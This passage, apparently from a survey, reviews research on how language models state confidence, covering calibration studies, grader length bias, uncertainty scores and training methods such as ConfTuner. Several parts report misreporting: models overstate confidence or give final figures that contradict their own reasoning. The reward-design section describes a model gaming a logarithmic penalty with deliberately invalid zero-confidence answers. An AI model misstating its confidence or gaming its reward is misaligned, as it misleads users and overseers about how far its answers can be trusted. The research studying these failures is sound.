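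*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a smaller test from September 2026, in which models answered 41 financial questions three times each from a folder of documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer and averaged 98.5%, but its accuracy was 83%. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated. Among answers where it stated at least 90% confidence, its average confidence was 94.5% and its accuracy was 94.8%. The automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong, so the true gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy was probably smaller.

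The largest gap comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that proved suitable, its average stated chance was 62%, and it resolved nine, or 10%. Predicting its own future work is harder than judging a finished answer. The selection rule may also have widened the gap, since it favours problems whose difficulty the model underestimated. The estimates were still useful for deciding what to try first. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model resolved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

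### Why the answer depends on the question

Xiong's team suggested that models overstate their confidence because they imitate how people talk, but did not test this explanation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide evidence that later training also contributes. They compared six openly available models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, by asking for a percentage confidence in each of four possible answers to a question. Average ECE was 0.39 before this training and 0.61 after it in the usual chat format. These figures are not comparable with Xiong's, because three of every four answers the models judged were wrong.

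The same team presented identical answers either as the model's own or as the user's. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage, the figure was 18 points higher on average for answers presented as its own. When it used words, on a scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points after conversion to numbers. This bias may explain why self-probing, which asks about the answer in a new chat, helped GPT-4.

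Ghosh, Kumar and Garg's *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that slightly different prompts produced confidence scores that barely correlated. Stated confidence appeared well calibrated because it clustered near the models' overall accuracy, but it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement between sampled answers had a worse ECE but separated right from wrong answers about twice as well. This supports Xiong's case for sampling, although all five models tested were small. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* also reports that reliability depended strongly on the prompt, but some prompts produced well-calibrated scores.

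### Words instead of numbers

People say "probably" more often than "70%". Such a phrase could still be useful if a model used it differently from people, as long as the model was consistent. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this by measuring how often a model was right when it used each phrase. On one dataset, GPT-4o was right in 20 of the 31 answers it called "fairly certain", so the phrase corresponded to an accuracy of about 65%.

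Such values did not transfer well to other datasets. Across seven models, the average ECE was 0.082 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.177 on other datasets, which was slightly worse than the 0.166 from simply asking for a number. Even the order of the phrases changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found a similar problem in 13 newer models. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a statement from how rarely its other sampled answers contradicted it, then compared that estimate with the phrases the model used. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but that model's phrases all corresponded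 to similar levels of confidence, so mixing them up added little error. The order of phrases seemed more stable than in the earlier study, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. Without that category, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

### Calibration and honesty

Honesty depends on whether a model's stated confidence matches its own estimate, while calibration depends on accuracy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the difference with a football referee who is honest but wrong when he trusts a linesman's mistaken offside call and repeats it.

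Xiong's team compared stated confidence only with accuracy, so their results cannot show whether a model reports its internal estimate. If a model states 90% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it may have estimated 90% and reported that honestly, or it may have accurately estimated 60% and overstated it. The calibration error is the same in both cases. A model can also be calibrated by always stating its overall accuracy, without using any estimate for the particular answer.

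*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activations contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that the direction the study measured for stated confidence is almost at a right angle to the direction for accuracy (cosine similarity below 0.04). This suggests that some overconfidence occurs because models fail to report available information. It is not evidence of an intention to deceive, because the process that produces the stated number may not use the accuracy information.

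*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the mismatch persists in models that use extended reasoning. Their wording matched their internal confidence only moderately and remained decisive on difficult tasks. The result depended strongly on how the researchers estimated internal confidence, so the same model may seem more faithful under one method than another.

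## Testing uncertainty scores and training models to state confidence

A model's internal activations may hold information about accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out, and researchers can read those activations directly. Chen and colleagues did this in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, with Xiong as joint first author.

### Activations behind right and wrong answers

The team gave LLaMA 2 7B prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". A language model's final step turns a hidden state into a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. The team applied that step early, at layer 26 of 32, to the hidden state of the prompt's subject, such as "Beats Music". They counted the model's eventual answer as activated if it ranked among the 50 most probable tokens at that point. In one hand-checked set, 81% of the 278 correct answers were activated, compared with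 only 24% of the 87 wrong ones.

This test needs someone to mark the subject of every prompt. To avoid that, the team measured how strongly each token of the prompt activates a candidate answer. The pattern tends to be sharper for correct answers, and the entropy score measures how sharp it is:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(s) over all prompt tokens)

E = −(sum of wᵢ × log wᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the candidate's probability at prompt token i, and a low E means a sharp pattern. Entropy alone separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of up to 0.76.

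Activation Decoding uses this signal while the model writes. It multiplies the probability of each likely next token by exp(−λE), where λ sets the strength of the adjustment, so tokens with sharp patterns become more likely. The adjustment is small because each sᵢ lies between 0 and 1, which limits the difference between two candidates' entropies to about 0.12. At λ = 0.5, one of the settings the team tried, the formula as printed changes the odds between two tokens by at most about 6%, so it can reverse their ranking only when their probabilities are already close.

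The 8.6-point gain on TruthfulQA's misleading questions was in a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness. It came from the largest model, LLaMA 2 70B. That model's share of truthful answers fell from 68.8% to 65.7%, but its share of informative answers rose from 78.3% to 90.0%, as it declined to answer about half as often. On three sets of factual questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 0.9 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and dataset. The method made generation 23% slower. It cannot supply facts the model never learned, and the team often saw methods of this kind introduce new errors while correcting old ones.

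### Whether repeated sampling is worth the cost

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. A second model groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy:

semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of P(group) × log P(group))

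Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France five times and words its answer differently each time, and each answer has equal weight. If every wording counted separately, the entropy would be log 5, or 1.61, the highest possible for five answers. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so it is 0 if all five mean Paris and 0.67 if three mean Paris and two mean Lyon.

The method usually needs five to ten model calls per question. In *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, Xiong, Santilli and colleagues (2024) examined whether the extra calls are worthwhile. They compared methods across 72 combinations of six datasets, six models and two prompting strategies. In over 65% of these, sampling several answers improved AUROC by at most 0.02 over methods that use one answer. Repeated sampling had a clear advantage only on questions that test factual knowledge. Probes,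 which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, did well mainly on mathematics and truthfulness.

Sampling did much better in Xiong's 2023 study, in which five samples greatly improved GPT-3.5's AUROC on school mathematics. Part of the difference probably comes from the baseline, because the earlier study compared sampling with stated confidence, which barely beat guessing on that dataset. Single-answer methods can also use the model's word probabilities.

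The scores from different methods correlated only moderately, so they may capture different signs of uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues therefore combined several features of a single answer, and this simple combination matched or beat the best existing methods. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities would then need much less computation to get good uncertainty estimates.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews conflicting studies of stated confidence and word probabilities. It reports that the better signal can depend on how the two are compared, even for identical answers.

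### How answer length can inflate a score

Computing AUROC requires knowing which answers are right. Free-text answers are usually graded automatically, and automatic graders make mistakes. Santilli and colleagues showed that these mistakes can favour some uncertainty methods over others. Xiong was the sixth of eight authors on their paper and the second author on the 2024 workshop paper that preceded it.

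Some uncertainty scores depend on the length of the answer. One common score, sequence probability, multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens scores 0.59 and one of 20 tokens scores 0.12. The longer answer looks far less certain, even though its individual tokens are just as probable.

Some graders also penalise length. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that match. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because only one of its six words matches. With a pass mark of 0.5, which several earlier studies used, the grader marks this correct answer as wrong.

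The next table combines the two biases, with an equal number of answers in each row.

| Answers | Uncertainty score | True label | Grader's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | Low | Right | Right |
| Short and wrong | Low | Wrong | Wrong |
| Long and right | High | Right | Wrong |
| Long and wrong | High | Wrong | Wrong |

The uncertainty score here depends only on answer length, which carries no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. However, every answer the grader marks right is short. Two thirds of the answers marked wrong are long, and the score rates all of these as less certain than the ones marked right. The other third are short and tie with the ones marked right. The measured AUROC is therefore ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.5, or 0.83.

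Random grading errors do much less harm. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, the paper's derivation simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

When a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and a true AUROC of 0.70 as 0.66. Both measurements are too low, but the better method still ranks first.

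To see how often this matters, the team tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders on four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty methods when graders compared wording, but came last when a language model did the grading.

Four people also checked each of 450 answers from one model. Two graders matched their judgments most closely: a large language model that compares each answer with the reference, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to judge factual consistency. A version of ROUGE-L that ignores the answer's length came next, but a model can inflate its score by listing several answers. The team recommends language models as graders, but advises researchers to check them against human judgments before using them on a new task.

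A language model used as a grader can have its own biases, and if the same model also helps to compute the uncertainty score, its errors may affect both the grades and the score. Santilli's team also suspects that writing style could influence both a grader and a model's stated confidence, but did not test this. Their experiments covered only question answering, with models of about seven billion parameters.

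### Whether models know when they break an instruction

*Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2024), with Xiong as second author, studied whether uncertainty scores can detect when a model fails to follow instructions. An accurate response can still fail in this way, such as a summary of the solar system that names planets when the user asked it not to. Semantic entropy is a poor fit for this task because two answers can both follow an instruction and mean different things.

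The team first used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a simple program can check. With four small models, six uncertainty methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.61, and stated confidence never exceeded 0.53. But IFEval mixes several problems together:

- Incorrect answers were longer on average, which favours scores that depend on length.
- Confidence also reflected the general quality of an answer. LLaMA 2 7B gave an average confidence of 7.4 out of 9 to good answers that broke the instruction, and 7.0 to poor answers that followed it.
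- Some models made more obvious mistakes than others, so their failures were easier to detect.

To separate these effects, Heo and colleagues built a benchmark in which every model judges the same answers. In its controlled version, GPT-4 wrote correct and incorrect answers of similar length. For example, one task is to write a short résumé that includes the words "friends" and "Hanson". The easy test compares correct answers with ones that leave out both words, and the hard test compares them with answers that leave out only one. The realistic version uses answers from five models and leaves their lengths unchanged. In both versions, GPT-4 removed answers of low general quality.

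The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models.

| Method | Easy | Hard | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "follows instructions" | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Sequence probability | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Probe on internal activations | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

In the second method, the model chooses between "follows instructions" and "does not follow instructions", and the score is the probability it gives to the first choice. Sequence probability looked useful on realistic answers but did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, which is further evidence of the length bias that Santilli's team described. The probes did better than stated confidence on easy and realistic answers, so the activations contained information missing from the stated numbers. No method was reliable on subtle mistakes.

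Instructions to avoid all punctuation were an exception to the general pattern. The models followed them only 10% to 24% of the time, yet their confidence separated success from failure relatively well. Heo's team suggests that the models can recognise this mistake, but that their training data strongly biases them towards using punctuation.

Because the new benchmark gives every model the same answers, it measures how well a model judges a given text, which may differ from how well it detects its own failures. The models it tests are also old. Dong, Zhang and colleagues report in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that advanced models now score close to the maximum on IFEval, but warn that such scores do not guarantee reliable results when users phrase their requests differently. Newer models have fewer failures to detect on this test, but they are not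 necessarily better at detecting them.

### ConfTuner

Models were still overconfident when prompted, and the probes suggested that the models contained better information than their stated confidence reflected. ConfTuner is a training method intended to close this gap. Xiong was the second of the paper's four authors, after Yibo Li.

A model first answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a number from 0 to 100. Just before it writes the number, it has a probability for each of the 101 options. ConfTuner compares all of these with the outcome through a loss that Li and colleagues call the tokenized Brier score:

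loss = sum over i from 0 to N of qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

Here qᵢ is the probability that the model states i, N is the top of the scale, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each term is the Brier score for one possible statement, weighted by how likely the model is to make it. If a model is 60% likely to state 100 and 40% likely to state 50, the loss is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for a right one.

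Like the ordinary Brier score, this loss is lowest on average when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. Stating 70% gives an average loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 100% gives a loss of 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.30. A model that states 40% half the time and 100% the other half also averages 0.30, even though its mean stated confidence is 70%. The loss is therefore lower for a consistent 70% than for varying numbers that average 70%.

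Li and colleagues proved this in general. The average loss is a weighted average of the losses for the individual statements, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the statement with the lowest loss, which is always the available number closest to the true chance. The proof describes the best possible outcome of training but does not guarantee that a real model will reach it. The team notes that data quality and the training process also matter.

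Earlier training methods needed a target confidence for each question. SaySelf estimated one by sampling 100 answers to each of 90,000 questions. LACIE used 10 answers to each of 10,000 questions and a model to rate how confident they sounded. ConfTuner requires only a label for whether an answer is right, so one answer per question is enough. It needed 2,000 questions and four minutes of training on four graphics processors, compared with 26 minutes for LACIE and two hours for SaySelf.

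The team trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually need several steps of reasoning. It tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four other datasets, covering trivia, common sense, school mathematics and misleading questions. The next table gives averages over all five datasets. In it, "best rival" means the best of SaySelf, LACIE and an ensemble that averages stated confidence over three prompts.

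| Model | ECE: original | ECE: best rival | ECE: ConfTuner | AUROC: original | AUROC: best rival | AUROC: ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

On individual datasets, ConfTuner had the best ECE and the best AUROC in 13 of 15 comparisons each. Calibration transferred unevenly to new tasks. LLaMA's ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.04 on trivia but only from 0.15 to 0.14 on common-sense questions, and Qwen's did not improve on mathematics. Training LLaMA on mathematics instead gave better calibration on mathematics and common sense but worse results on the other three datasets.

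Models trained to state their confidence as numbers also did better than the original models when they used "high", "medium" and "low" instead, with an average AUROC of 0.63 to 0.66 compared with 0.52 to 0.57.

A trained LLaMA could also estimate confidence for GPT-4o's answers. Its estimates had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Asking GPT-4o three times and averaging gave an AUROC of 0.64, slightly better than LLaMA's, but a worse ECE of 0.15. On two of the five datasets, GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own. Santilli's team warned about this kind of overlap, although here it would be more likely to favour GPT-4o's confidence than LLaMA's.

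Much of ConfTuner's benefit comes from putting confidence scores on the right scale. The team also tested LLaMA without ConfTuner training by asking it whether its answer was true and using the probability it gave to "true" as the confidence score. The average AUROC was 0.669, almost the same as ConfTuner's 0.674, but the ECE was 0.34, compared with ConfTuner's 0.11. The original model could already separate right from wrong answers about as well, but only through a white-box method.

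Better confidence scores had some practical use. When the trained Qwen model revised every answer to which it gave less than 50% confidence, its accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.3% on HotpotQA and from 40.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA, while the original model got slightly worse. But training lowered accuracy on some tasks. On common-sense questions, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 71% to 67% and Ministral's from 68% to 62%.

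### Rival training methods

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, is the main alternative. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) applies it to confidence in an answer the model has already given, much as ConfTuner does. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains the answer and the confidence together in a method named RLCR. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its reward as

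reward = y − (q − y)²

where q is the stated confidence and y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that accurately states its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so better answers always earn more.

The choice of the Brier score matters here because the model controls its answers as well as its stated confidence. Suppose it has a 30% chance of being right. With the Brier score, an attempt with accurate confidence receives an average reward of 0.09, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence receives 0. A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence, but the attempt would then average about −0.31, so the deliberately wrong answer would receive a higher reward. In a small prediction task, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty soon gave invalid answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right. With the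 Brier score, it reached 34% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

Reinforcement learning can improve calibration while making failure prediction worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that RLCR and two similar methods improved the Brier score and ECE during training but lowered AUROC. The models tried only a few confidence values for each question, so they had little chance to discover better ones. A preparatory training stage doubled the number of values they tried and improved all three measures.

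The most specific criticism of ConfTuner concerns reasoning models, which may discuss their confidence before they state it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied ConfTuner to a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. About 22% of the responses mentioned a confidence figure in the reasoning. In 28% of those, the final figure differed from that one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model and 0.1% for the paper's own method. In a typical case, the model ended its reasoning at about 60% and then stated 20%.

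ConfTuner's loss applies only to the final confidence number, so it does not enforce consistency between that number and the reasoning. This could waste useful information, since Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models become better calibrated as their reasoning progresses. However, a mismatch does not show which of the two figures is more accurate, and the test was run by a competitor on a type of model ConfTuner was not designed for. Li and colleagues had already said that extending ConfTuner to more complex conversations was an open question.
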